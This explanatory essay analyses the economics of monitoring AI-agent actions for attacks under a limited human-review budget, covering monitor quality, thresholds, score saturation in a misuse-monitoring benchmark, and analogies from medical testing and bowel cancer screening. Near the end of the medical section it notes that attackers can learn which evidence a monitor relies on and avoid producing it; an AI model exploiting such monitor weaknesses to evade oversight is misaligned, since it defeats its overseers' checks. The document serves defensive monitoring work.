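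Their conditions cover the model used here, in which the signal equals the true state times the signal's quality, d′, plus normal noise. They also noted that because the value of useful information starts out flat but must eventually become positive, it has to rise at an increasing rate for a while. People will therefore buy a substantial amount of information or none, and a small change in price can move them from one to the other.

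The company could draw the wrong conclusion from a small trial upgrade. Suppose each unit of d′ costs £150,000 a month. Going from 1 to 1.5 would cost £75,000 and return only £47,000, but going from 1 to 3 would cost £300,000 and return £320,000. In practice, later units probably cost more than early ones, which weakens the case for upgrading further, but a poor return on the first step is still weak evidence about the return on later ones.

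The flat start can also appear when quality is measured by the number of independent observations instead of d′. Chade and Schlee pointed out that it can vanish under this measure, because the first observation then separates the possibilities quickly. However, *The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) uses essentially this measure and still finds a flat start for problems with two possible states, such as attack or no attack. The marginal value starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. Because d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent observations, four readings of an action at d′ = 0.5 are equivalent to one at d′ = 1. One reading at d′ = 0.5 is worth 0.06 review-costs to the company, four are worth 1,035 and sixteen are worth 28,200. Repeated readings by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the company would need more of them to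 get the same value.

Keppo and colleagues also found that demand for information is highest when people are most uncertain. The company, by contrast, is almost sure that any given action is harmless.

The fixed budget is one exception to the flat start. In an example from Chade and Schlee, a decision-maker starts out indifferent between the options, so even a slight hint is valuable because it breaks the tie. Similarly, a company that will read 10,000 actions anyway has no reason, without a monitor, to prefer one set of 10,000 to another. A monitor with d′ = 0.1 would raise the expected number of attacks in the set it reads from 1 to 1.3, and one with d′ = 0.5 would raise it to 3.4. The monitor that is worth 30 pence a month to a company buying its reviews one at a time is worth about £12,000 to a company that has already paid for 10,000.

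De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition on the information alone that makes its first increment worthless whatever the decision-maker wants. When information is too good to meet the condition, its first increment has value in some decision problem. A bell-curve monitor can't meet it, because a company that was exactly indifferent about reviewing would gain from even the smallest d′.

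Even a little information also has value if it occasionally shows for certain whether an action is an attack. A simple rule that recognised 1 attack in 100 and never flagged a harmless action would be worth 999 review-costs a month, nearly as much as the company's whole monitor.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, generalized this idea. Whitmeyer measures information by how far it moves beliefs on average and lets the decision-maker choose the most useful form of a given amount. The value of information then has no flat start and never shows increasing returns. The proof relies on mixing. Using a good source half the time gives half its value on average, so value can always grow at least in proportion to the amount of information. If the information instead takes its least useful form, the first increments are almost always worthless.

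The company can mix in the same way by running a stronger monitor on a random sample of actions. A monitor with d′ = 2 that reads 4% of actions is worth 4% of 28,200, or about 1,130 review-costs, slightly more than the present monitor is worth when it reads everything. So a stronger monitor that is too expensive to run on every action may still be the better purchase if it costs less than about 25 times as much per action.

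### When the score distributions have other shapes

All these figures assume that attack scores have the same spread as harmless ones. Attack scores may well vary more, since some attacks are blatant and others look like ordinary work. The table keeps the average attack score one standard deviation above the average harmless score and changes only the spread of the attack scores.

| Standard deviation of attack scores | Area under the ROC curve | Attacks among the 10,000 highest scores |
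|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 25 |

The monitor with the smallest area under the ROC curve catches by far the most attacks. When attack scores are spread widely, many attacks score lower than typical harmless work, which reduces the area, but many others score very high. When the spread is narrow, nearly all attacks look mildly suspicious and almost none reach the top 1%, so reading the top 1% catches fewer attacks than reading 10,000 actions at random, which would catch one. The ROC curves of these monitors cross, so the best monitor depends on the budget.

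With the narrow spread, the company could catch more attacks by reading actions that score near 1.33 instead of those with the highest scores. Attacks are most common near 1.33, where their share of actions is 3.9 times their share among all actions. Reading the 10,000 actions closest to that score would catch about 4 attacks instead of 0.4.

Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, proved the general rule that an organisation that can act on only a fixed share of cases, and wants to find as many rare ones as possible, should rank cases by their likelihood ratio and work down the list until it reaches the limit. The likelihood ratio of a score is how common the score is among attacks divided by how common it is among harmless actions. The rule works because each action takes one review, and actions with a higher likelihood ratio are more likely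 to be attacks. Fraiman and Fraiman compare their result to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms.

When the scores of attacks and harmless actions form two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so reading the highest-scoring actions is already the best rule. A company that doesn't know the shapes of the curves but has enough examples of attacks can check whether the ratio rises this way by comparing how often past attacks and harmless actions received each score.

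Fraiman and Fraiman also showed that the best rule under a capacity limit is the same as the rule that makes the fewest errors at a different base rate. At the company's 1% budget, the least suspicious action that is read has a likelihood ratio of 6.2. A classifier designed only to minimize errors would flag the same actions if its base rate of attacks were set to 14%. Developers can therefore build the budget into standard training software by weighting attacks more heavily. In tests on credit-card defaults in Taiwan, Fraiman and Fraiman got better results when they included the limit in training than when they trained a standard classifier and set its threshold afterwards.

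They illustrate the rule with a rare class whose values follow a bell curve and a common class with much heavier tails, so extreme values nearly always belong to the common class. When the rare class makes up 1% of cases, the rule that minimises errors flags nothing until the centres of the two classes are about 8.7 units apart, while the rule with a fixed capacity always finds some region worth searching.

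A milder version of the same problem could easily arise in monitoring. Suppose 2% of harmless actions, perhaps routine security tests, score three standard deviations higher than the rest. To stay within its 10,000 reviews, the company would have to raise the threshold from 2.33 to 3.11, and these actions would still fill most of the reviews. The monitor would flag only 1.7 attacks a month instead of 9.2.

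The exchange rate would also change, because it depends on the high end of the harmless distribution. It doesn't depend on the shape of the attack distribution, provided an improvement raises all attack scores by the same amount. With the group of security tests, raising d′ by 0.5 is worth as much as multiplying the number of reviews by 1.7, rather than by 3.4. Paying for those extra reviews instead of the upgrade would cost about £37,000 a month, rather than £120,000. The company should therefore check its own harmless scores before relying on the exchange rate. It can recompute the rate without any examples of attacks by lowering the threshold by Δ and counting the extra flags.

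### Measures for low false positive rates

The company can only tolerate false positive rates below 1%, and that range contributes about 0.0005 to its monitor's area under the ROC curve of 0.76. Doubling the monitor's recall in this range would therefore barely change the area, and a developer could raise the area considerably without helping the company.

The obvious replacement is recall at the false positive rate the budget allows. If the budget may change, the company can average recall over the range of rates it might use, which gives a partial area under the curve. For rates from 0 to 1%, the monitor's average recall is about 5.5%.

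The choice of measure can change which real monitor looks better. In the misuse-monitoring benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, several language models rated single messages from an agent for signs of a harmful task that a user had split into innocent-looking steps. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, had an area of 0.877, and Qwen3.5 2B, with a twelfth of the parameters, had 0.863. But at a false positive rate of at most 10%, Mistral's recall was 35% and Qwen's was 69%. A buyer who compared areas would have chosen the monitor that caught about half as many harmful cases at that limit. Some of the difference in recall may come from ties in Mistral's scores rather than from how well the models distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones.

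The same caution applies to d′. A developer who knows only the area can convert it with d′ = √2 × z(area), but this assumes bell curves of equal width. For the monitor in the previous table whose attack scores have a standard deviation of 2, the conversion gives 0.63, while calculating d′ from its recall at the 1% budget gives 1.66. The second figure describes how the monitor performs in use, so a company comparing two monitors should calculate d′ at the false positive rate where it will operate.

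Some monitors flag more actions than people can review, and recall alone then overstates what they achieve. Fraiman and Fraiman propose a measure for this case:

adjusted recall = recall × (audit budget ÷ share flagged)

Adjusted recall assumes that reviewers pick at random among the flags, and it equals ordinary recall when the flags fit within the budget. The detector from Abbasi and colleagues has 77% recall and a 19% false positive rate. With a 1% budget and very rare attacks, its adjusted recall at that threshold is about 4%, less than half that of the company's weak monitor. The detector would probably do better at a higher threshold, but the published operating point doesn't show how much better.

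### Coarse scores and the saturation floor

The bell-curve model lets the company place its threshold anywhere, but language models often give scores as whole numbers from 1 to 10. If a monitor gives the top score to 5% of harmless actions, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 5% of them. Pramod and colleagues call this share the saturation floor. A monitor whose floor is above the audit budget has no operating point within that budget.

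Floors appeared across a wide range of monitors. One monitor rated the intent of everything in a conversation, including outside material the agent had read. Running on the model Gemma 4, it gave the top score to 63% of harmless cases in the tests of planted instructions. In those harmless cases the agent had ignored the planted instruction, so the monitor was reacting to the instruction rather than to anything the agent did. Its area under the curve was 0.52, practically chance.

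A monitor with a high area can still have a high floor. On harmful tasks split into steps, another monitor on the same model had an area of 0.925 and a floor just above 10%, so it couldn't meet the benchmark's 10% budget. Pramod and colleagues tried three main designs on Gemma 4 against each of the two kinds of misuse, and at a tighter budget of 2%, five of the six combinations had no operating point.

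Gaps lower on the scale can cause similar problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one whole-number score per message in these tests. When Pramod and colleagues flagged only scores of 10, it caught 55% of harmful cases with no false alarms. Flagging 9s as well raised the false positive rate to about 14%, so its recall at a 10% budget was only 55%, despite an area of about 0.945. GPT-5.6 Luna also gave single whole-number scores, but its two monitors that read the whole conversation had recall of at least 96%. So whole-number scores are a problem only when many harmless cases share a score near the threshold.

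An organisation can get below a floor by breaking ties at random. If 10% of harmless actions share the top score and the budget is 1%, reviewers can read a random tenth of the flags. Varying that fraction reaches any point on the straight line between the bottom left corner of the ROC curve and the first operating point. Random tie-breaking also fills the gaps between later operating points. With Haiku, an organisation with a 10% budget could read every action scored 10 and a random 73% of those scored 9. If flagging all the 9s and 10s would catch 95% of harmful cases, this would catch about 84%, compared with 55% from reading only the 10s.

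Choosing at random among tied cases makes the budget usable but doesn't rank those cases. Even if every attack received the top score, a monitor with a floor of 10% would catch only a tenth of them on a 1% budget. The monitor with an area of 0.925 would therefore flag at most 10 of the company's 100 attacks a month, if its scores behaved the same way at the company. The company's own monitor, with an area of 0.76 and no ties, flags 9.

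If the company has to pay for each review, it would do even worse with the saturated monitor. A floor of just over 10% means the top score can multiply the odds of an attack by at most slightly less than 10. A review is worth its cost only if that factor is about 10 or more, so the company would lose a little money on these flags even in the best case. Reviewing a random sample of them wouldn't help, since each flag is equally likely to be an attack. The monitor would therefore have no value to the company, however many attacks received the top score.

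Finer scores can lower the floor with little extra effort. For most of their models, Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings, which produced scores in steps of 0.2 or less, although many harmless cases still received the top rating every time. They also recommend counting how many different scores a monitor produces. This count can reveal a scoring failure without any labelled attacks. In one test, a setting made Qwen3.6 use up its allotted output before giving a rating, and the software recorded the lowest score instead. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, and the area fell from 0.967 to 0.500.

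## Doctors' decisions: thresholds and skill measured together

The company in these calculations is invented, but economists have estimated both kinds of gain for real doctors. One study examined which patients doctors scan for a blood clot in the lung, and another examined which patients they diagnose with pneumonia. In both, helping doctors tell sick patients from healthy ones was worth far more than changing their thresholds. The size of the difference depends on the costs the economists assumed, which they arrived at in very different ways.

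### Choosing whom to scan

A pulmonary embolism is a blockage, usually a blood clot, in an artery of the lung. It can be fatal, and its main symptoms, chest pain and shortness of breath, have many other causes. Emergency doctors can order a CT scan when they suspect an embolism. The scan costs about $300 and catches about 83% of embolisms. A false positive exposes the patient to blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. The doctor's estimate of the patient's risk corresponds to a monitor's suspicion score, and the scan corresponds to a human review.

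Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, studied 1.9 million emergency visits to more than 6,600 doctors by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. The doctors scanned 3.8% of the patients, and about 7% of the scans were positive. The tenth of doctors who scanned least scanned 1.7% of their patients, and the tenth who scanned most scanned 8.2%. Doctors who scanned more also had a smaller share of positive results. If they were scanning more only because their patients were sicker, that share should have been larger, so they probably had lower thresholds for scanning.

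To estimate each doctor's threshold, Abaluck and colleagues looked at marginal patients, the ones the doctor only just decided to scan. Suppose one doctor scans everyone with more than a 4% chance of a positive result, and another scans everyone above 5%. Their average results also depend on how many high-risk patients each sees, but about 4% of the first doctor's marginal patients and 5% of the second's will test positive.

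Insurance records don't show which patients a doctor hesitated over. Abaluck and colleagues therefore predicted each patient's chance of being scanned from the patient's medical history and the doctor's habits. They treated the tenth of scanned patients with the lowest predicted chance as marginal. A typical doctor had ordered only about 11 scans, so many had no marginal patients at all. For those doctors, the economists worked backwards from how results improved, across the whole sample, as the predicted chance of a scan rose. In words, their equation is

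chance of a positive scan = doctor's threshold + error in weighing risk factors + average margin above the threshold

The last term is zero for marginal patients. The middle term measures how badly doctors rank patients. Two risk factors that make doctors equally likely to order a scan should also raise the share of positive results equally, but often they didn't. Doctors scanned patients with a history of prostate cancer slightly less often than other patients, yet those scans were over 50% more likely to be positive. For patients who had been in hospital in the previous 30 days, doctors underestimated the chance of a positive scan by about 11 percentage points. They gave too much weight to heart disease and chronic lung disease, which cause symptoms similar to those of the condition being tested for. On average their estimates were off by 2.3 percentage points, which is large relative to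 the average threshold of 5.6%.

### What each correction was worth

Abaluck and colleagues then simulated two changes separately. In one, every doctor whose threshold was too low raised it to the best level. In the other, doctors kept their thresholds but gave every recorded risk factor its correct weight. The table uses figures from *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*.

| | Actual decisions | No overtesting | Correct weights |
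|---|---|---|---|
| Patients scanned | 71,314 | 35,140 | 81,410 |
| Share of scans positive | 7.0% | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| Medical benefit | $57.5m | $46.3m | $106.8m |
| Net benefit | $13.5m | $21.4m | $49.1m |

Ending overtesting would halve the number of scans and raise net benefit by about 60%. Doctors would miss some embolisms that they now find, so the medical benefit would fall by a fifth, but the savings would be larger than that loss.

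In the published figures, correct weights make the net benefit 3.6 times as large, an increase of 264%. Most of the increase comes from better choices about whom to scan. Scans rise by 14%, while positive results rise by 50%. At the old positive rate, the extra scans would account for only about 28% of the extra positive results. The accepted manuscript instead gives an increase of more than 300% and attributes it mainly to additional testing.

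Some of the apparent gain could come from fitting the weights to chance patterns in the data. Abaluck and colleagues checked for this by estimating the weights on half the data and simulating decisions in the other half. The safer estimate of net benefit is the one from this check, $41.6 million, which is about three times the actual figure.

This improvement in discrimination requires no new scanner or information about patients. Five risk factors, three of them recent hospital stays or surgery, account for roughly 60% of the possible gain. For the company, the equivalent would be reweighting the evidence its monitor already has, which could cost little more than changing a threshold. The weights should be corrected together, though. In some cases, correcting only one made the simulated outcome worse because the old error had been offsetting some of the overtesting.

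Abaluck and colleagues attribute the difference between the two gains partly to the size of the errors. Doctors who overtested set their thresholds about 1.7 points too low on average, compared with the 2.3-point error in estimating risk, and losses grow with the square of the error. The worst outcomes also differ, since an unnecessary scan wastes a few hundred dollars and may lead to unnecessary treatment, while a badly ranked patient may go home with an untreated embolism.

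### How the cost of a false positive changes the answer

The best threshold depends on several estimates. Abaluck and colleagues valued the treatment of a real embolism at $25,000, based on a 2.5% reduction in the risk of death and a value of $1 million for a life. They put the cost of treatment, including its medical risks, at $4,500. With these values, if 4% of patients without an embolism test positive, a scan is worth ordering when the chance of an embolism is above about 2.8%. The chance of a positive scan at that threshold is 6.2%, which is higher because it includes false positives.

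The 4% figure came from the only study they knew of that had measured it. They also tried lower rates.

| False positive rate of the scan | Best threshold | Doctors overtesting | Scans avoided | Gain in net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.2% | 84% | 51% | about 60% |
| 3% | 5.0% | 67% | 31% | 12.5% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Changing one assumption by one percentage point removes most of the proportional gain from better thresholds. The gain from correct weights is more robust. It would be even larger at a lower false positive rate, although it depends on the value placed on a life.

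The comparison understates the potential gain from correcting doctors' thresholds, since Abaluck and colleagues didn't count the gain from lowering thresholds that were too high. They left this out because the answer depended heavily on how they assumed thresholds were distributed, and a few doctors who tested far too little could account for large losses.

### Reading X-rays for pneumonia

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2021; journal version 2022), Chan, Gentzkow and Yu allowed doctors to differ in both threshold and skill. They used chest X-rays taken between 1999 and 2015 in emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. From about 5.5 million X-rays they kept 4.66 million, read by 3,199 radiologists.

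An X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so at a given hospital and time, radiologists saw similar mixes of patients. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next 10 days. They couldn't count false positives directly, because once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

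They could still test whether the radiologists were equally skilled. Suppose two radiologists have the same skill and similar patients, but one diagnoses pneumonia in 8 of every 100 patients and the other in 10. The second has a lower threshold. The two extra diagnoses may catch zero, one or two cases that the first radiologist would miss, but they can't add any misses. So if skill is equal, each additional diagnosis should reduce misses by between zero and one.

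In the data, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, with about 29 more misses for each additional 100 diagnoses. Differences in thresholds alone can't produce this pattern, and neither can differences in skill that are unrelated to how often radiologists diagnose. So the less skilled radiologists must have been diagnosing more patients.

The same pattern could arise if some radiologists saw sicker patients than others. Chan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis at 44 hospital stations where the radiologists' patients had similar ages. There, each additional 100 diagnoses went with 34 more misses, while the patients' recorded characteristics predicted only 2 more. They also tried 1,024 combinations of controls for patient characteristics, and none brought the relationship close to zero.

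The pattern may also occur outside medicine. Chan and colleagues cite a 2018 study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and others, which found that lenient judges' extra releases led to about as much additional crime as releasing the same number of defendants at random would have.

Chan and colleagues separated skill from thresholds by fitting a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of how ill the patient is. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the illness. It averaged about 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist behaved as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis.

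If every radiologist had average skill, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. If they instead all weighed missed diagnoses against false positives in the same way, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 29%, and the variation in miss rates would hardly change.

### Why the best threshold depends on skill

A less accurate radiologist can be less sure that a patient who looks healthy really is. When a miss is much worse than an unnecessary diagnosis, that radiologist should diagnose more people. Let a be skill, β the cost of a miss relative to an unnecessary diagnosis, v the level of illness that counts as pneumonia, and z the inverse of Φ. The best threshold for the signal is

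t* = [v − √(1 − a²) × z(β/(1 + β))] ÷ a

Chan and colleagues estimated v at 1.635, so 5.1% of the patients at risk had pneumonia. With β at 6.7, a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill should diagnose pneumonia in about 12% of the patients at risk, and one at the 90th percentile in about 9%. Requiring both to diagnose at the same rate would make at least one radiologist's decisions worse.

Both radiologists would still use the same threshold probability, 1/(1 + β), or 13%. Only the signal that corresponds to a 13% chance differs between them. For the same reason, the company shouldn't keep its old score threshold when it replaces its monitor. Suppose it paid for each review and raised d′ from 1 to 1.5. If it left the threshold at 2.80 rather than lowering it to 2.29, its net benefit would be about 7,100 review-costs a month instead of 10,400, a loss of about a third. If it instead read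 the 10,000 highest-scoring actions, the threshold would adjust automatically.

A better radiologist should usually diagnose fewer people, whereas the company should flag more as its weak monitor improves. Chan and colleagues' formula covers both cases. When a condition is uncommon and skill is very low, the best policy is to diagnose no one. As skill improves, the best threshold first falls, then rises. Their estimates put the turning point at a skill of about 0.72, just below the radiologists' 10th percentile. If pneumonia were as rare as the company's attacks and the relative harm of missed and false diagnoses stayed the same, the turning point would be about 0.95, higher than the skill of at least 90% of the radiologists.

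### Comparing the policies

Chan and colleagues used the model to compare several policies. They measured how much of the gap between current and perfect decisions each would close, treating a missed diagnosis as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary one.

| Policy | Misses per 100 cases of pneumonia | Unnecessary diagnoses per 100 cases | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current decisions | 19.4 | 127 | 0% |
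| Best single threshold for everyone | 20.0 | 123 | −0.3% |
| Best threshold for each level of skill | 19.2 | 127 | 0.4% |
| Raise the least skilled quarter to the 25th percentile | 17.5 | 124 | 6% |
| Two readers for each X-ray | 10.8 | 95 | 35% |

The single threshold makes outcomes slightly worse on these estimates, but the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the effect could easily be zero or slightly positive. Thresholds suited to each radiologist's skill help very little, an effect also statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary of their research in Microeconomic Insights, the economists add that skill-based thresholds would be hard to put into practice because hospitals often can't observe a radiologist's skill.

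The two-reader policy puts radiologists in random pairs and combines their signals before deciding. Its 35% is an upper limit because the simulation assumes the two make independent errors. Chan and colleagues point out that radiologists at the same location may share some errors. Two readers of average skill with independent errors would have a combined skill of about 0.92. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, their combined skill would be about 0.885, and more than half of the improvement would be lost.

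The measure also leaves out the cost of the second reader's time and of training the least skilled quarter. A hospital would have to compare the 35% with the cost of doubling its readings, and the gain from training with the cost of providing it.

### When changing the threshold wins

Better thresholds add little value partly because of how Chan and colleagues decided how bad a miss is. They inferred from the radiologists' own behaviour that a miss is 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, then used that figure to judge the same behaviour. Radiologists at the 10th and 90th percentiles acted as if a miss were 5.6 and 7.9 times as bad, so few radiologists could be far enough from the best threshold to lose much.

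Chan and colleagues also varied the costs used by the planner, who stands for society or a hospital system. Raising the skill of the least skilled quarter of radiologists remained better than setting a single threshold throughout the range from 5.6 to 7.9. The threshold policy did better only when the planner's costs were very different from the radiologists'. At the extreme, if a miss has no cost, no one should receive a diagnosis, and a threshold that stops all diagnoses achieves that whatever the radiologists' skill.

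Suppose, in a less extreme case, that the planner thinks a miss is exactly as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. The table implies that current decisions produce about 146 errors for every 100 cases of pneumonia. Two readers would reduce that to about 106 if they kept weighing errors as radiologists do now. Diagnosing no one would produce 100 errors, all misses, and would need no radiologists. This would not be a sensible way to treat pneumonia, but it shows that a large enough disagreement about how bad each error is can make a crude threshold better than a big improvement in skill.

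Abaluck and colleagues, by contrast, took their costs from outside the doctors' decisions and found a substantial gain from better thresholds when the false positive rate was 4%. The company should likewise estimate the harm of an attack independently of its current threshold. If it inferred the value of a catch from that threshold, it would conclude that the threshold was about right. If the independent estimate is far from what the threshold implies, retuning could be the better investment.

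### How far the results carry over to monitoring

Chan and colleagues criticise the earlier study for assuming that doctors rank patients alike and differ only in their thresholds. Their own results suggest that this assumption could matter, because if less skilled doctors order more scans when they are less certain, an economist who assumes equal skill may blame those doctors' low rate of positive results on poorly chosen thresholds.

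Abaluck and colleagues had partly tested for this by letting doctors differ in how much they learned about patients beyond the insurance records. In this version, which used half the doctors and fewer risk factors, the standard deviation of thresholds rose from 3.9 to 5.1 percentage points, and the average error in weighing risk factors hardly changed. The spread in thresholds therefore seems real, but the dollar figures still come from the simpler model.

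Some of the apparent errors in weighing risk factors may have another explanation. Doctors may have had good reasons, not recorded in insurance data, for not scanning some patients who had recently been in hospital. Perhaps fewer of these patients had chest symptoms, or treatment would have helped them less. Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, although they found no obvious link between most of the neglected risk factors and the value of finding an embolism. The more often doctors had such reasons, the more the estimate overstates the gain from correct weights.

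Both conditions were also far more common than the company's attacks. About 1 emergency visit in 380 ended with a positive scan, 26 times the company's base rate, and pneumonia was about 500 times as common as the attacks. The radiologists were much better at their task than the company's monitor is. Their overall recall was about 81% at a false positive rate of about 7%, which gives a d′ of roughly 2.3 under the bell-curve assumption. Pooling two independent readers would raise that to about 2.9. Raising d′ by half a unit has quite different effects when it starts at the company's 1, so the 35% can't be applied to its monitor.

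Finally, blood clots and pneumonia don't change in response to how doctors look for them, so a risk factor that predicted embolisms last year will probably predict them next year. But if attackers learn what evidence a monitor relies on, they can avoid producing it, and the monitor may then catch fewer attacks than its past performance suggests.

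## Bowel cancer testing: a lower cut-off or a better score

In bowel cancer testing the threshold is a published number, whereas the economists who studied embolism scans and chest X-rays had to infer thresholds from doctors' decisions. England began lowering its bowel cancer threshold in 2026. Researchers have also developed a better score based on the same test.

The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures the blood in a stool sample, in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram (µg/g). Tumours and large polyps often bleed, so a high reading may indicate one. If the reading reaches a cut-off, the health service offers a colonoscopy, in which a doctor or nurse examines the large bowel with a camera. The reading corresponds to the company's suspicion score, the cut-off to its threshold and the colonoscopy to its human review. Colonoscopies need trained staff, so England has fewer of them than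 it could use. They are also uncomfortable and occasionally cause serious injury.

England's screening programme posts a FIT kit every two years to everyone aged 50 to 74, and until 2026 its cut-off was 120. GPs also order FIT for patients with symptoms that could mean cancer, with a cut-off of 10. Cancer is much rarer among the people screened. Screening with a cut-off of 20 would find it in about 1 in 480 of them, while about 1 in 80 patients with symptoms has it.

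### Lowering the cut-off for screening

NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) announced that the screening cut-off would fall from 120 to 80, starting in February 2026 and covering all of England by March 2028. Scotland has always used 80, and Wales already uses it too. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) explains that a phased change gives screening centres time to recruit staff. The committee considers 20 the best cut-off, according to Cancer Research UK, and recommends working towards it as capacity allows.

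In *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*, Whyte and Sun (2025) predicted the effects of each cut-off in England over a year. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the number of extra positive tests per extra cancer found, compared with the row above.

| Cut-off (µg/g) | Positive tests | Follow-up procedures | Cancers found | Extra positives per extra cancer |
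|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 102,551 | 132,955 | 6,292 | – |
| 100 | 118,093 | 153,106 | 6,624 | 47 |
| 80 | 139,566 | 180,945 | 6,955 | 65 |
| 60 | 172,250 | 223,318 | 7,286 | 99 |
| 40 | 232,652 | 301,629 | 10,763 | 17 |
| 20 | 393,667 | 510,382 | 12,088 | 122 |

Lowering the cut-off from 120 to 80 leads to 36% more procedures and finds 11% more cancers. Lowering it all the way to 20 leads to 284% more procedures and finds 92% more cancers. At 120, the programme finds one cancer for every 16 positive tests. Lowering the cut-off to 80 finds one more cancer for every 56 additional positives.

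The procedure totals are probably too high. They work out to 2.3 colonoscopies for each person under 60 who attends, compared with 1.1 for each person aged 60 to 74. Whyte and Sun apparently divided the number of procedures in 2023 by the number of attendances in 2022, when the programme was inviting fewer people in their fifties. This doesn't affect the percentages, because the same ratios apply at every cut-off.

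The step from 60 to 40 looks wrong for another reason. People with less blood in their stool should be less likely to have cancer, yet in the table a positive test between 40 and 60 is nearly six times as likely to mean cancer as one between 60 and 80. The programme examines only people above its cut-off, so its records can't show how many cancers lie below it. Whyte and Sun took that information from a 2014 pilot, which found 73 cancers at readings of 20 or more. Of these, 21 were between 40 and 60, and only 4 were between 60 and 100. With so few cases, sampling error can easily distort the size of a single step.

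But chance may not explain all of it. The same pilot found 471 advanced adenomas, the polyps most likely to turn into cancer, and they show the same jump, with 168 between 40 and 60 but only 50 between 60 and 100. Chance is unlikely to produce such a large gap with this many cases, so there may also be an error or a mismatch in the pilot counts.

Until better data arrive, it seems safer to treat lowering the cut-off from 120 to 40 as one step, which produces 29 extra positives per extra cancer found. The official forecast for 80 is no more reliable than the rest of the table, because its 663 extra cancers a year are based on a difference of four cancers in the pilot, between two counts that Whyte and Sun had to interpolate.

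### Capacity keeps the cut-off high

The number of cancers found is a poor measure of what screening achieves, because colonoscopy also prevents cancer by removing polyps. In Whyte and Sun's long-run model, screening finds about 3,700 cancers each year at a cut-off of either 20 or 120. But at 20 there are 8,306 fewer cases of bowel cancer in total, and 3,706 fewer deaths, than at 120. At 80 there are 867 fewer deaths than at 120.

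Whyte and Sun suggest judging any use of extra colonoscopies by the net benefit per additional examination, and their figures allow a rough estimate. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. If a QALY is worth £20,000, lowering the cut-off from 120 to 80 yields about £94 million a year in better health and lower treatment costs. That is about £2,700 for each additional examination, including later check-ups. The last step, from 40 to 20, still yields about £1,150 per additional examination.

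An examination probably costs less than that. *Cost-effectiveness of FIT and a FIT-based model to optimise symptomatic diagnosis* (Thomas, Mandrik and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of about £585 for each avoided referral in an economic model of patients with symptoms. Screening colonoscopies may cost more because they often involve removing polyps. The estimate also compares near-term examinations with benefits that take about 25 years to arrive in full. Even so, the best cut-off appears to be far below 80, as the committee believes.

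England is like a company that has used up its audit budget even though reviewing the least suspicious action it reads is still worth more than the review costs. In that case, the useful investment is more reviewers. The charity Bowel Cancer UK made this point in the committee's 2018 consultation, calling the shortage of colonoscopy and pathology capacity the biggest barrier to the best programme. But more capacity costs money. NHS England expects the new cut-off to save £32 million a year, which matches the fall in cancer treatment costs in Whyte and Sun's model. That figure leaves out the cost of the extra colonoscopies.

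A programme with a fixed number of colonoscopies can still choose whom to test, how often and at what cut-off. *Colorectal Cancer Screening within Colonoscopy Capacity Constraints* compared 525 simulated strategies for Ireland. Testing people aged 60 to 72 every four years with a cut-off of 10 prevented 15% more deaths than a strategy with a cut-off of 40, and used 6% fewer colonoscopies. The simulation assumed that everyone takes every test, which no real programme achieves. For England, Whyte, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing the design of a repeated fecal immunochemical test bowel cancer screening*, concluded that extra capacity should go first to starting screening at a younger age, and then to lowering the cut-off.

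The choice also depends on what the programme is trying to maximise. *Impact of changes to the interscreening interval and faecal immunochemical test threshold* used the English pilot to compare two ways of reducing the number of colonoscopies. Raising the cut-off from 120 to 180 would reduce colonoscopies by 29%, cancers found by 6% and cancers prevented by 30%. Testing every three years instead of two would reduce them by 36%, 20% and 32% respectively. Raising the cut-off is therefore better if finding cancers matters most, but the longer interval gives up slightly less prevention for each colonoscopy avoided.

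Lowering the cut-off would catch only some of the missed cancers. *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers* studied a programme that already used a cut-off of 80, where almost half of the patients diagnosed within two years of a test had received a negative result. Of 257 such patients, 121 had a reading of at least 10. A cut-off of 30, the best balance according to the study, would reduce missed cancers by 28% and require about 48 more colonoscopies a week. The other 136 patients had readings below 10, so even the cut-off of 10 used for patients with symptoms would have missed them. Finding their cancers would require other evidence or another test later.

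### A better score for patients with symptoms

Doctors usually have more information about a patient with symptoms than the FIT reading alone. *COLOFIT* (Crooks, West and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that combines the reading with age, sex, platelet count and the average size of red blood cells, which tends to fall when slow bleeding depletes the body's iron. The model was fitted to 34,435 patients in Nottingham and estimates each patient's risk of bowel cancer within a year. A risk of 0.64% corresponds to a FIT reading of 10.

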